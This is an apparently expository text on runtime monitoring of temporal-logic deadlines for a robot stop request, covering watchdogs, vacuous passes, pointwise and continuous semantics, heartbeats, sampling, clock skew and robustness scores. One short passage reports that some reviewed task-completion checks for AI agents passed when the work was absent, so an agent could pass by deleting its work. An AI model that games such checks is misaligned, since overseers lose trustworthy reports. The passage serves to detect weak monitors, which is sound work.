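The interval can only narrow, so after a miss it can fail to reflect later changes in the signal. In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10. It breaks the limit at 20 s, exceeds it most at 30 s, recovers at 35 s and breaks it again from 40 s to 45 s. The upper end of the interval falls to −5 at 30 s and stays there, so the monitor shows neither the recovery nor the second violation.

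Their remedy is a *causation monitor*, which marks whether each new instant contributes to a violation, contributes to satisfaction or is irrelevant. Suppose our robot misses a request at 0 s, obeys one at 60 s and misses one at 120 s. An ordinary monitor reports "violated" from 10 s on, while a causation monitor also marks the new miss at 130 s. A quantitative version measures how far each instant is from contributing to a violation, which restores the information about recovery.

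### Preventing the miss

A monitor of the plain deadline formula reports a miss only when T has passed, which is too late to prevent it. Prevention takes a *watchdog*, a timer that starts with the request and forces a stop if the robot hasn't halted in time. It must trip no later than T minus the worst-case stopping time. If the brakes need at most 2 s to bring the robot from full speed to a halt, the watchdog must trip at 8 s:

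- G(request → F_[0,8](halted ∨ brake))
- G(brake → F_[0,2] halted)

Together these imply the plain deadline, since the two times add up to 10 s. An ordinary monitor of the first formula reports a violation at 8 s, so it can serve as the watchdog if its report triggers the brakes. Any delay in the watchdog itself must also be subtracted, so if the brakes engage 0.3 s after the timer runs out, the timer must run out at 7.7 s.

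On trace C, the watchdog would have applied the brakes at 8 s and the robot would have met its deadline. On trace D, if the watchdog cancels its timer when a person takes control at 6 s, the robot drives on unsupervised from 7 s. The watchdog should instead check at 8 s whether the robot is halted or a person has control at that moment, and keep watching if a person does.

The watchdog must be set for the longest possible stopping time, which is often uncertain. Dokhanchi and colleagues discuss a drone that must reach 600 ft within 5 minutes of a take-off command. With one minute left, being 10 ft short is less alarming than being 100 ft short, but whether the drone can reach 600 ft in time depends on its climb rate, which varies with the air and the payload. They conclude that a climb rate fixed in advance would have to be very conservative. Similarly, if a robot might take 3 s to brake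 on a wet floor, the watchdog must trip at 7 s, and it will then force a hard stop on some robots that were about to stop gently by themselves.

Using the current speed avoids many of these unnecessary stops. Braking from 2 m/s to 0.05 m/s in 2 s is a deceleration of 0.975 m/s², so a robot that has already slowed to 0.5 m/s needs only about half a second more. The watchdog could wait until about 9.5 s before intervening, provided the speed sensor is right.

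A monitor with a model of the brakes can also report a miss before T. *Runtime Verification* defines verdicts relative to a particular system, so only continuations that the system can produce count. If the robot needs at least 1.5 s to stop from full speed and is still at full speed just after 8.5 s, the miss is already certain, but this is half a second too late to prevent it.

### When there was no request

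Logicians call it *vacuous satisfaction* when a trace satisfies the plain deadline formula only because it contains no request. Nobody may have pressed the button during the test, or someone may have pressed it without the signal reaching the log. The monitor's output is the same in both cases and doesn't show whether the robot can stop.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple check for vacuous passes. A tester evaluates the claim that the formula's "if" part never happens, here G ¬request, on the same trace. If the claim is true, the pass was vacuous. The check must cover exactly the period in which a request could affect the formula. For G_[0,100](request → F_[0,10] halted), that period is 0 to 100 s, so a request at 103 s doesn't count. A tester can tell an unused button from a broken one only by pressing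 it and looking for the request in the log.

A second check from the same work finds parts of a formula that a test never exercised. It replaces one atom with "false" and tests whether the formula is still true. On trace A, the halt-or-return formula (d) stays true without *returned* but becomes false without *halted*, so the halt alone satisfied it. If (d) stays true without *returned* on every trace in a test campaign, no test depended on a handback.

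Vacuous checks do get into use. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, examined the checks in their own published catalogue that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They found 47 that had all been through review but passed when the thing to be checked was absent, so an agent could have passed by deleting its work.

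## Does it matter at which moments the system is observed?

A robot has a speed at every instant, but its log is a list of entries with gaps between them. A formula can be true of the run and false of the log because we evaluate it at different moments in each. *Continuous semantics* evaluates formulas at every instant of real time, while *pointwise semantics* evaluates them only at the moments when the log has an entry. According to Ho and colleagues, continuous semantics suits atoms that describe states, such as "halted", and pointwise semantics suits atoms that describe instantaneous events, such as "stop button pressed". The verdicts on traces A to E in the earlier tables all use continuous semantics.

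### Two truth conditions for until

In a log, entry i has a timestamp τᵢ and lists the atoms that are true at that moment. The two truth conditions for φ₁ U_I φ₂ differ only in what counts as a moment:

| | Pointwise | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is true at | entry i | time t |
| if there is | an entry j, no earlier than i | a time t′, no earlier than t |
| with this delay in I | τⱼ − τᵢ | t′ − t |
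| and φ₂ is true at | entry j | time t′ |
| and φ₁ is true at | every entry strictly between i and j | every time strictly between t and t′ |

Bouyer and colleagues give a small run on which continuous and pointwise semantics disagree. A system is in state a from time 0 and enters state c at time 3.2, and its log has one entry for each of these times. The formula is F_≤2 F c, "at some moment in the next 2 time units, c is still to come". It is true under continuous semantics because c is still to come at time 1, for example. It is false under pointwise semantics because their until requires t′ to come strictly after t, so the outer F needs an entry after time 0 and no later than time 2, and the log has none. Under the definition used here, the present moment counts, so F_[0,2] F c is true under both semantics. They disagree again if the interval is changed to (0,2].

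They also evaluate ¬a U c, "not in a until in c". The system is in a up to 3.2, so the formula is false under continuous semantics. Under pointwise semantics it is true, because the log has no entry between the two at which a would make it false. The same can happen with the requirement that the robot stay safe until it halts. If the log for trace E has entries only for the request and the halt, safe U_[0,10] halted is true of the log, although the robot was in the forbidden zone at 5 s.

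### Logs that record only changes

Suppose that the robot's logger writes an entry only when a request arrives or the robot starts or stops moving. Trace A then has an entry at 0 s (request, moving) and one at 8 s (halted). Trace B has a further entry at 9 s (moving). For the request at 0 s, the verdicts are:

| Requirement | A, continuous | A, pointwise | B, continuous | B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
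| F_[0,10] halted | True | True | True | True |
| F_[0,5] F_[0,5] halted | True | False | True | False |
| F_[10,10] halted | True | False | False | False |
| G_[10,15] halted | True | True | False | True |

The plain deadline comes through unharmed. It needs one entry with "halted" in it, and coming to rest produces one.

Under continuous semantics, F_[0,5] F_[0,5] halted is equivalent to F_[0,10] halted. Under pointwise semantics, it also needs a log entry between 3 s and 5 s, and there isn't one. Any formula that puts one deadline inside another can have this problem, because the inner deadline can only be measured from an entry that falls within the outer one. *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL* (Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey, 2005) gives a short example, in which "b exactly 1 from a moment exactly 1 from now" means "b exactly 2 from now" only under continuous semantics. The deadlines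 of the detector, planner and brakes can still be added up, because each part hands over at an event, such as the brake command, that has an entry in the log.

On trace A, the punctual formula F_[10,10] halted is false of the log because no event was logged at exactly 10 s, although the robot had been standing still for two seconds. The error on trace B is worse. G_[10,15] halted is true of the log even though the robot drives throughout that period, because the log has no entry in the period at which "halted" could be false. As Brandt, Kalaycı and colleagues (2017) point out in *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic*, a log can even satisfy "a contradiction holds exactly 1 time unit from now" if it has no entry then.

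Brandt and colleagues worked with logs from Siemens gas turbines, whose sensors record a new measurement only when it differs from the previous one by a fixed margin. Engineers search these logs for events such as an "active power trip", in which the power stays above 1.5 MW for at least 10 seconds and then, within 3 seconds, drops below 0.15 MW for at least a minute. Such events can happen between measurements, so the researchers chose continuous semantics and attached each fact to an interval of time instead of a single timestamp.

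We then have to decide what was true between entries. The natural choice for a log of changes is to carry the last value forward, but the true value may differ from it by almost as much as the smallest change the logger records. If the logger ignores speed changes of less than 0.1 m/s, a robot whose last entry is 0.04 m/s could be moving at 0.13 m/s, well above the 0.05 m/s that counts as halted.

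### Which semantics can express more?

Observing the system between entries also lets us write requirements that we couldn't write otherwise. Suppose that after a request the robot must brake and then hand over control, both within 10 seconds of the request. Call these events *brake* and *handback*. F_[0,10](brake ∧ F_[0,10] handback) allows up to 20 seconds, because the inner operator starts counting again at the brake. F_[0,10] brake ∧ F_[0,10] handback enforces the 10-second deadline but allows the robot to hand over control before it brakes.

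Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey found a way round this under continuous semantics. Adapted to the robot, it splits the 10 seconds in half and joins three cases with "or":

- F_[0,5] brake ∧ F_(5,10] handback
- F_[0,5](brake ∧ F_(0,5] handback)
- F_(0,5](F_(0,5) brake ∧ F_[5,5] handback)

The last line covers runs on which both events fall in the second half. If the robot brakes at 7 s and hands back control at 9 s, we can pick the moment 4 s, which is 3 seconds before the brake and exactly 5 seconds before the handback. But under pointwise semantics we can't pick 4 s, because nothing happens then and the run has no entry for it.

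They prove that no other formula built from the timed until can express the requirement under pointwise semantics. For every candidate formula they construct two logs that have no entries until shortly before the deadline, followed by many entries packed closely together. One log meets the requirement and the other doesn't, but the candidate has the same truth value on both. Adding the past-time operator "since", written S, makes the requirement expressible. The formula F_[0,10](handback ∧ (¬request S brake)) requires a handback within the deadline and a brake before it, with no new request in between.

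D'Souza and Prabhakar (2005), in *On the expressiveness of MTL in the pointwise and continuous semantics*, independently proved the general result that MTL is strictly less expressive under pointwise semantics, for finite logs. One half of it is easy to see. Ho and colleagues turn a log into a signal by adding an atom *silent*, which is true at every instant without an entry. A continuous formula can then imitate a pointwise one by skipping the silent instants. F_[0,5] F_[0,5] halted, for example, becomes

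F_[0,5](¬silent ∧ F_[0,5](¬silent ∧ halted))

and this is false on trace A, just as the pointwise version is.

Foughali (2026), in *Revisiting the expressiveness of Metric Temporal Logic*, shows that this half fails if two entries can have the same timestamp. Suppose one log has "brake, 8 s" followed by "handback, 8 s", and another has the same entries in reverse order. A pointwise formula can distinguish the logs because it can refer to the next entry. Both logs become the same signal, with both events at 8 s, so no continuous formula can distinguish them. Neither semantics is then more expressive than the other. The objection applies to Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey, whose logs may repeat timestamps, but not to D'Souza and Prabhakar, who require timestamps to increase. It seems correct, and it matters in practice because a logger that rounds to whole seconds will often give a brake and a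 handback the same timestamp. Foughali proposes a mixed semantics that keeps both the order of the entries and the moments between them.

The gap also depends on the language. Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) has named clocks, so a formula can start a clock at the request and check that the clock reads at most 10 at the handback. *On the Expressive Equivalence of TPTL in the Pointwise and Continuous Semantics* (Holla, Deka and D'Souza, 2021) proves that TPTL with "since" is equally expressive in both semantics.

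### When the log goes quiet

Let *stopped* be the entry that the robot writes when it comes to rest, and *action* the entry that it writes for every movement command it carries out. Two requirements after a stop request look as though they ask for much the same thing:

- F_[0,10] stopped, "a halt event occurs within 10 seconds"
- G_(10,∞) ¬action, "no action occurs after 10 seconds"

Suppose the log has no entries after the request. The halt-event formula is false and the no-action formula is true. A robot that obeyed and then stood still could have produced this log if it doesn't write *stopped* entries, but so could a robot whose logger crashed at the moment of the request. If the logger crashed, the no-action formula counts the run as a successful halt even if the robot is still acting, whereas the halt-event formula counts it as a missed deadline, which somebody then investigates.

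Switching to continuous semantics doesn't help, because an event atom is false at every instant without a recorded event, so ¬action holds throughout those gaps. We also can't drop the no-action formula, because a robot can write *stopped* at 8 s and drive off at 9 s.

The usual repair is a *heartbeat*, an entry that the logger writes at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. If the period is 1 second, the requirement on the logger is

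G(heartbeat → F_(0,1] heartbeat)

The round bracket is needed because with [0,1] every heartbeat would count as its own successor. A log with no heartbeats also satisfies the formula, so we need to add request → F_[0,1] heartbeat. The limit should be somewhat longer than the period, or a heartbeat that arrives after 1.01 s will raise an alarm.

Heartbeats without actions are evidence of a halt. If the heartbeats stop as well, the log is no longer evidence either way, and the monitor should report "undecided" until someone checks the robot. It shouldn't report a violation, because a stop button that cuts power to the whole robot also stops the logger. A logger meant to confirm such a stop needs its own battery.

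Steady heartbeats don't guarantee that every action is logged. If separate processes write the heartbeats and the actions, the heartbeats can continue after the action logger has crashed. If a second controller moves the wheels without logging anything, the log will show steady heartbeats and no actions while the robot drives. Each heartbeat also covers only the time before it. If the logger fails 0.1 s after a heartbeat, an action 0.4 s later goes unrecorded, and the monitor detects the missing heartbeat only after that.

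Including a measurement in each heartbeat helps. If every heartbeat contains the current speed, the log for trace A has an entry at 10 s showing a halted robot, and the log for trace B has several entries between 10 s and 15 s showing a moving one. The pointwise verdicts in the table above then all agree with the continuous ones. The remaining errors come from changes that occur between heartbeats.

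### Sampling every half second

Suppose that the logger records the speed and the state of the stop request every 0.5 s. If the robot lurches forward from 12.1 s to 12.3 s, the samples at 12.0 s and 12.5 s both show it at rest. If it halts just after a sample, the halt appears in the log almost half a second late. The request can appear late as well, and this can make a response look faster than it was. A request at 0.1 s appears at 0.5 s, and a halt at 10.4 s appears at 10.5 s, so the log shows a delay of 10.0 s when the real delay was 10.3 s. (All of this assumes that the timestamps themselves are right.)

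Furia and Rossi (2010), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, work out when a verdict on the samples carries over to the continuous run. They first require that, after any atom changes, all atoms keep their values for at least one sampling period, a condition they call "non-Berkeleyness". With a period of 0.5 s, the 0.2 s lurch violates this condition. So does a request that is true only for an instant, so the robot must latch the request, keeping it true for at least 0.5 s. Noise can also violate the condition, because *halted* can flip many times a second if the measured speed hovers around 0.05 m/s.

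Samples can't establish that the condition holds, because changes that violate it can occur between samples. The condition has to be justified another way, such as by the motor's known response time or a filter that suppresses short flips.

Many monitors need a weaker condition, *bounded variability*, which limits the number of events in any unit of time. Ho and colleagues explain that without such a limit, a monitor might have to store an unlimited number of timestamps. With a response window of [5,10], for example, it must store the time of every request from the last 10 seconds. If at most two requests can arrive per second, that is about 20 timestamps. Excluding Zeno runs guarantees only that the number of events in each second is finite, which isn't enough.

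Furia and Rossi then adjust the time bounds. Ten seconds is 20 sampling periods, or 20 steps. If the robot really halts within 10 seconds of a request, a halted sample appears within 20 steps, so the lack of one proves a miss. In the other direction, a halted sample between l and u steps after the request proves only that the robot was halted at some moment more than l − 1 and less than u + 1 periods after it. A halted sample within 20 steps therefore guarantees only a halt in under 10.5 s. To guarantee the 10-second deadline, the formula for the samples must be

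G(request → F_[1,19] halted)

with the bounds counted in steps. The lower bound rises from 0 to 1 because the uncertainty extends in both directions, and a bound of 0 could admit a halt that ended just before the request. For a robot that is moving when a single request arrives, we get:

| First halted sample after the request appears | Real delay | Deadline of 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Within 19 steps | Under 10 s | Met |
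| At 20 steps | Between 9.5 s and 10.5 s | Undecided |
| At 21 steps or later | Over 10 s | Missed |

Furia and Rossi prove that no tighter bounds work for every formula if the translation keeps the formula's structure. To narrow the undecided band, we have to sample faster. With a period of 0.1 s, the band runs from 9.9 s to 10.1 s, and the atoms need to hold their values for only 0.1 s.

For "always", the adjustment widens the interval instead of narrowing it. To prove G_[10,15] halted, we need halted samples at every step from 19 to 31 after the request, which adds half a second at each end. This rule also lets us prove the punctual formula F_[10,10] halted. The rule for "eventually" can't, because it would require a halted sample no earlier than step 21 and no later than step 19. But under continuous semantics G_[10,10] halted means the same thing, and halted samples at steps 19, 20 and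 21 prove it.

Their guarantee covers formulas in which no temporal operator is inside another. The plain deadline qualifies despite its G, because they evaluate every formula at all moments, which already implies the G. The hold formula F_[0,10] G_[0,5] halted doesn't qualify. If the robot stands still from 8.1 s to 13.2 s, it holds long enough, but the samples show it at rest only from 8.5 s to 13.0 s. That is 4.5 s, so the translated formula is false. For this formula we can count samples by hand. If the atoms change slowly enough, 11 halted samples in a row prove a 5-second hold, and 9 or fewer rule one out. With 10 samples, the hold lasted between 4.5 s and 5.5 s.

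## Whose clock measures T, and when does it start?

The truth conditions for MTL and STL assume a single exact clock, so every moment of a trace lies on the same time line and t′ − t is the true time between moments t and t′. A real stop request passes through several machines, each with its own clock, and takes time to travel between them. Someone therefore has to choose which event starts the 10 seconds and which clock counts them.

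### Which event starts the deadline?

Suppose a robot asks its supervisor to take over within 10 seconds. The robot sends the request at 0 s. The supervisor's tablet receives it at 0.3 s and displays it at 0.8 s. The supervisor understands it at 3.0 s and takes control at 10.6 s.

| *request* stands for | Time | Delay until control is returned | Deadline of 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand sent | 0.0 s | 10.6 s | Missed |
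| Demand received | 0.3 s | 10.3 s | Missed |
| Demand displayed | 0.8 s | 9.8 s | Met |
| Demand recognised | 3.0 s | 7.6 s | Met |

Every row uses the formula G(request → F_[0,10] returned), and the rows differ only in which event counts as *request*. A stop button raises the same question, because the press, the arrival of the message and the controller's recognition of it as a stop command happen at different times.

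When the count should start depends on where the 10 seconds came from. If the robot has 10 seconds of clear aisle ahead, the count must start when the demand leaves the robot, because the robot keeps moving while the message travels. If the 10 seconds are a person's time to react, it is fairer to start when the tablet displays the demand. Starting when the person recognizes the demand is hard to justify, and no log can record that moment. At best, a log records a substitute, such as a tap on "acknowledge".

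Late starting events also hide failures. If *request* stands for "stop message received" and the network drops the message, the trace contains no request and satisfies the formula vacuously. A separate deadline for delivery closes this gap:

- G(sent → F_[0,0.5] received)
- G(received → F_[0,9.5] halted)

Together these guarantee a halt within 10 s of sending, and a lost message violates the first formula.

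### Two clocks that disagree

Suppose the console timestamps the request, the robot timestamps the halt, and their clocks differ by at most 0.2 s. We assume for now that this difference stays constant throughout the run. If the console timestamps the request at 100.0 s and the robot timestamps the halt at 109.9 s, the measured delay is 9.9 s, but the true delay could be anything from 9.7 s to 10.1 s.

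| Measured delay | Deadline of 10 s |
|---|---|
| 9.8 s or less | Met |
| More than 9.8 s, up to 10.2 s | Undecided |
| More than 10.2 s | Missed |

Clocks also run fast or slow, which we call *drift*. Let δ be the largest possible difference between the clocks at the moment of the request, and suppose that the robot's clock gains or loses at most a fraction ρ of the time that passes. If the true delay is d, the robot's clock advances by between (1 − ρ)d and (1 + ρ)d. For a measured delay m this gives

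(m − δ)/(1 + ρ) ≤ d ≤ (m + δ)/(1 − ρ)

The robot has certainly met the deadline if m ≤ (1 − ρ)T − δ, and has certainly missed it if m > (1 + ρ)T + δ. The console's drift after the request doesn't matter, because nobody reads its clock again.

With ρ = 0.00005, drift over 10 seconds moves each threshold by half a millisecond, which hardly matters. But δ grows between synchronisations. Two such clocks can drift apart by 0.1 ms every second, so after 33 minutes they can differ by 0.2 s even if they started in agreement.

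Synchronising during the run causes a different error. If a program sets the robot's clock back by 0.2 s between the request and the halt, the measured delay is 0.2 s too short. A *monotonic clock* avoids this because it only counts forwards. But its zero point is arbitrary, so you can't subtract one machine's monotonic clock reading from another's.

We can avoid comparing clocks if the console timestamps both the request and the arrival of the robot's "halted" message. The measured delay is then the true delay plus the message's travel time, so a measured 9.9 s proves success, whereas with two clocks it was undecided. Proving a miss requires an upper limit on the travel time. The system model in *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) has a minimum and a maximum message delay, but the maximum can be infinite. In that case, a measured delay of a minute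 could still mean that the robot halted at 8 s and its message was very slow.

### Monitoring several machines at once

Working out the undecided cases by hand becomes impractical with more machines and longer formulas. Several research groups have built monitors for *partially synchronous* systems, whose clocks stay within a known bound ε of each other.

Skew can make the order of events uncertain, as well as their timing. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (Ganguly, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example a U_[0,6) b, with whole-number times and ε = 2. On one reading of the log, b happens at 4 and a ends at 5, so the formula is true. On another, a ends at 4 and b happens at 5, so it is false. The same problem arises when a robot's warning light must stay on until the robot halts, if the light and the robot have separate clocks.

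Their monitor replaces each timestamp with every time at which the event could have happened. It then uses a constraint solver to look for an order of events that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, and reports "true", "false" or both. To keep the searches small, it cuts the log into segments. After each segment, it rewrites the formula to cover only what remains to be checked, so a deadline of 8 may become 4 or 3, depending on how much time could have passed.

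In their tests, running time rose exponentially with ε and with the rate of events. They also ran the monitor on simulated trades between blockchains, in which each party must act by a deadline. When the skew was about as large as the deadline, they got both verdicts from the same log. They advise against setting a deadline comparable to the skew. For example, if a robot has a 0.3 s deadline and the clocks differ by a fixed amount of up to 0.2 s, only a measured delay of 0.1 s or less would prove that the robot met the deadline.

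Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*, give up some precision for speed. In their semantics, an STL formula is true if it is true for every set of clock readings within the bound, false if it is false for every set, and otherwise undecided. Their monitor cuts time into segments and lists the patterns that each signal could show in each segment, such as "false throughout" or "false, then true". It then evaluates the formula on these lists instead of searching through the orders of events. The lists allow some combinations of patterns that can't occur, so the monitor sometimes returns "undecided" when the exact answer is "true" or "false", but its "true" and "false" verdicts are always correct. It was up to a million times faster than an exact monitor. Running the exact monitor only on the undecided cases gives the same verdicts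 as running it on everything.

Their model doesn't limit how fast a clock may drift inside the bound. Each recorded change can be off by almost ε, so the measured time between a request and a halt can be off by almost 2ε. With T = 10 s and ε = 0.2 s, a measured delay must be 9.6 s or less to prove success, not 9.8 s. An online monitor also has to wait, because an event that arrives later could still belong to the last ε of the trace.

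On which clock should the 10 seconds be counted, then? Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, argue that choosing any one machine's clock is arbitrary, and also wrong, because the engineer who wrote the formula meant real time. Their monitor leaves the formula alone and finds all the moments at which it could be true under some permitted alignment of the clocks. To look for misses, we give it a formula that describes a miss:

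F_[0,90](request ∧ G_[0,10] ¬halted)

If the monitor finds no such moment, the robot met every deadline in the period, whatever the clocks were doing.

The method covers only a fragment of STL. The two halves of an "and" may each be possible under different alignments of the clocks, and tracking every alignment would take too much computation. The fragment therefore restricts "and", and allows "always" only in front of formulas without temporal operators. The formula above fits, but a violation of the hold formula, G_[0,10] F_[0,5] ¬halted, doesn't fit as written.

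Koll and Abbas tested a simplified version that can report a miss that could not have happened but never overlooks one that could have. On 6-second signals, with each clock within 0.05 s of true time, it finished in under 6 seconds for up to 57 machines when the formula had no temporal operators. The limit was 9 machines for an until formula and 6 for "eventually always". A robot, a console and a tablet are well within these limits, though the running time also depends on the signals. With the same formula and 63 machines, one recording took 0.2 s and another took 95 s.

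### Counting time in ticks

A *digital clock* counts only whole ticks. With one-second ticks and times rounded down, a request at 0.9 s and a halt at 10.1 s are recorded as 0 and 10, and so are a request at 0.1 s and a halt at 10.9 s. The first run took 9.2 s and met the 10-second deadline, but the second took 10.8 s and missed it. This rounding error is in addition to any sampling error.

Nothing can recover the lost time in a single recording. But an engineer proving that *every* run of a model meets a deadline sometimes needs to check only the runs in which everything happens at whole ticks. Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli showed this in 1992, and Furia and Rossi credit them with the underlying idea of *digitization*. Digitizing a run means choosing a threshold between 0 and 1, then rounding each time in the run down if its fractional part is at most the threshold and up otherwise. Different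 thresholds can give different digitizations of the same run.

*A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem* (2010) and *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (2018) both state two conditions under which whole ticks suffice:

- Every digitization of a run of the system is also a run of the system.
- If all digitizations of a run satisfy the requirement, the run itself does.

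The digitizations of any real-time run of the system are also runs of the system, by the first condition. The check on whole ticks has shown that they satisfy the requirement, so the original run does too, by the second condition.

The plain deadline meets the second condition if T is a whole number of ticks. If the request comes at 0.1 s and the halt at 10.9 s, rounding with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 and 11, which reveals the miss. Every other miss shows up under some threshold. Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli's result covers bounded response and requirements that something stay true for a fixed time. Requirements that depend only on the order of states also qualify, because rounding doesn't change that order.

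A window with a lower limit can fail the second condition. Suppose the robot must halt between 5 s and 10 s after a request. The request comes at 0.5 s, and the robot halts briefly at 5.2 s and 10.8 s. The delays, 4.7 s and 10.3 s, are both outside the window. If the threshold is below 0.5, the request moves to 1 s and the second halt to 11 s, a delay of 10 s. If it is 0.5 or more, the request moves to 0 s and the first halt to 5 s, a delay of 5 s. Every digitization therefore satisfies the requirement, although the real run violates it.

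The first condition can fail too. If a model's brakes always take between 10.2 s and 10.8 s, no run has both the request and the halt on whole seconds. A check of whole-second runs therefore finds no violation, although every halt is late. A check with ticks of 0.1 s would find the violations.

Ticks do reduce the memory that monitoring needs. Ho and colleagues report that a monitor for traces with whole-number times can run in memory that doesn't depend on the trace's length. For the window [5,10] and one-second ticks, the monitor only needs to store whether a request arrived at each of the last 11 ticks, however many requests there were.

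### Steps, simulated time and paused clocks

Unlike the clocks discussed so far, a step count isn't meant to track real time. "Halted within 10 steps" means within 5 s if every step takes at most 0.5 s, but it sets no limit in seconds if nothing limits the length of a step. A program waiting for a reply that never comes can remain on its third step forever, and a monitor that counts steps (as some monitors for AI agents do) will never report a miss. Limiting the length of a step takes a separate deadline, G(step → F_(0,0.5] step), which a clock outside the program has to measure.

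Measuring T in simulated time distorts the deadline when part of the system runs in real time. If a simulation runs five times faster than real time, a supervisor with 10 simulated seconds to take over has only 2 real seconds. If it runs at half speed, the robot's software has 20 real seconds to compute before a 10-second deadline, so it may pass the test but miss the deadline on the real robot.

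A clock inside a process can also stop when the process does. Suppose the operating system suspends the robot's controller from 4 s to 9 s while the wheels keep turning, and the robot halts at 12 s. If the controller counts only its own running time, it records a delay of 7 s and counts the deadline as met. A clock that keeps running during the pause would record the correct 12 s, but a watchdog inside the controller that should have applied the brakes at 8 s couldn't act before 9 s. The watchdog therefore has to run on hardware that doesn't pause with the controller. The monitors for partially synchronous systems don't solve this, because they assume a small ε and a clock that stops for 5 s violates that assumption.

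### A deadline that depends on the request

All the deadlines so far could be written into the formula in advance. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies a deadline that changes with every request. An emergency vehicle approaching an intersection requests that a roadside computer change the traffic light in its favour. The computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, so the time allowed is D = d/v, the vehicle's distance divided by its speed. At 100 m and 50 km/h this is 7.2 s, and at 20 m and 110 km/h it is 0.65 s.

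F_[0,T] can't express this deadline, because T must be a constant and D isn't known until the request arrives. Nikou and colleagues point out that the same restriction applies to metric first-order temporal logic, an extension of MTL in which events carry data. We could approximate the requirement with one formula for each range of D, such as

G((request ∧ 4 ≤ d/v < 5) → F_[0,4] decision)

but this takes up to a second away from the roadside computer, and narrower ranges need more formulas.

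They solve this by calculating the deadline when the request is made and sending it as data. The request event carries an identifier, the time of the request t_r and the absolute deadline t_r + D. The decision event carries the same identifier and its own time t_d, and the monitor checks that t_d ≤ t_r + D. The identifier also ties each decision to its own request, which none of the six robot formulas could do. The monitor still needs a timer to detect a missing decision.

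Clock skew matters again if one machine writes an absolute deadline and another reads it. Nikou and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating each interval from timestamps taken on the same machine. The computer that simulated the vehicle recorded the time just before it sent its first message and again when the decision arrived. This interval starts one message before the request itself, so it overstates the delay, and any decision measured as on time was in fact on time. A single clock timed the individual stages inside the roadside computer.

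The decision also depends on *attestation*, evidence of whether anyone has tampered with the roadside computer's software. The computer collects this evidence periodically, every 2 s in their set-up, so it already has some age when a request arrives. This adds a second deadline, t_d − t_a ≤ F, which starts earlier, when the evidence is collected at t_a, and where F is the maximum age of the evidence at the time of the decision. The monitor reports separately whether the evidence shows tampering, is too old, or is good but the decision came too late.

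Missing one deadline can hide a miss of the other. Since the evidence is older than the request, t_d − t_a is at least t_d − t_r. If F is no larger than D, every late decision also rests on evidence that is too old. The study's monitor checks the age of the evidence first, so it would report every such failure as old evidence. The study set F equal to D, so its monitor could not have reported any decision as late.

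The exchange took 423 ms on average over 50 trials and at most 624 ms, so every trial met the shortest deadline considered, 654.5 ms. When the researchers flooded the network with other messages, the average over seven trials rose to 539 ms and the longest delay to 656 ms, just over that deadline.

Old evidence had a much larger effect. Using the 50 measured delays, Nikou and colleagues calculated whether the computer could decide in time for 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of evidence. They counted a combination as feasible if at least 95% of the delays met both deadlines. With new evidence every 2 s, 46 combinations were feasible, compared with only 24 at 10 s, the longest interval the software allows. At 110 km/h, a vehicle must make its request at least 17 m away if the evidence is new, 78 m if it is 2 s old, and 323 m if it is 10 s old.

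These distances are optimistic, because D leaves no time for the light to change after the decision. They also come from one set of hardware, a simulated intersection, and an ordinary network instead of a vehicle radio link, so anyone working at another site would have to measure the delays there.

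## What does a robustness score say about a deadline?

The robustness score that STL monitors compute is *space robustness*, which concerns changes in the signals' values. *Time robustness* measures how far the signals could shift in time before the verdict changes. The two can rank the same runs in opposite orders, so anyone who reports a score, or builds a controller to maximise one, needs to know which kind it is.

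Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, motivate their score with a bounded-response requirement: whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. They plot two signals that satisfy this requirement, one so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail.

### Space robustness

We build the score from the atoms upwards. The score of an atom is its *margin*, the distance from the current value to the nearest value at which the atom's truth changes. The margin is positive if the atom is true and negative if it is false. For the atom "speed ≤ 0.05" it is 0.05 − v, where v is the current speed in m/s. The other scores follow from these rules:

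| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | The score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | The higher of the two scores |
| G_I φ | The lowest score of φ in the window |
| F_I φ | The highest score of φ in the window |
| φ U_I ψ | For each t′ in the window, take the lower of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score strictly between t and t′; the result is the highest of these |

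For a request at 0 s, the plain deadline is F_[0,10](0.05 − v ≥ 0). Its robustness score is 0.05 minus the robot's lowest speed in the window, by the rule for F_I. This gives the −0.25 already found for trace C, and +0.05 for trace A if the robot stops completely by 10 s.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive score means the formula is true and a negative score means it is false. A score of 0 can mean either, because a robot moving at exactly 0.05 m/s scores 0 for both "speed ≤ 0.05", which is true, and "speed < 0.05", which is false.

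The second result is about the size of the score ε. If ε isn't 0, every signal that stays less than |ε| away from the recorded one at every moment has the same verdict. Suppose the speed sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s. Trace C is still a certain miss, because 0.1 is less than 0.25. Trace A isn't a certain success, and no run can be with this sensor, because no run scores more than 0.05.

A delay also changes the signal's values, often by a lot. If the robot on trace A brakes steadily, it loses about 0.24 m/s every second. Delaying the whole run by 0.3 s then changes the speed at some moments by 0.07 m/s, which is more than 0.05, so the theorem no longer applies. But the delayed robot would still halt at 8.3 s, 1.7 s before the deadline.

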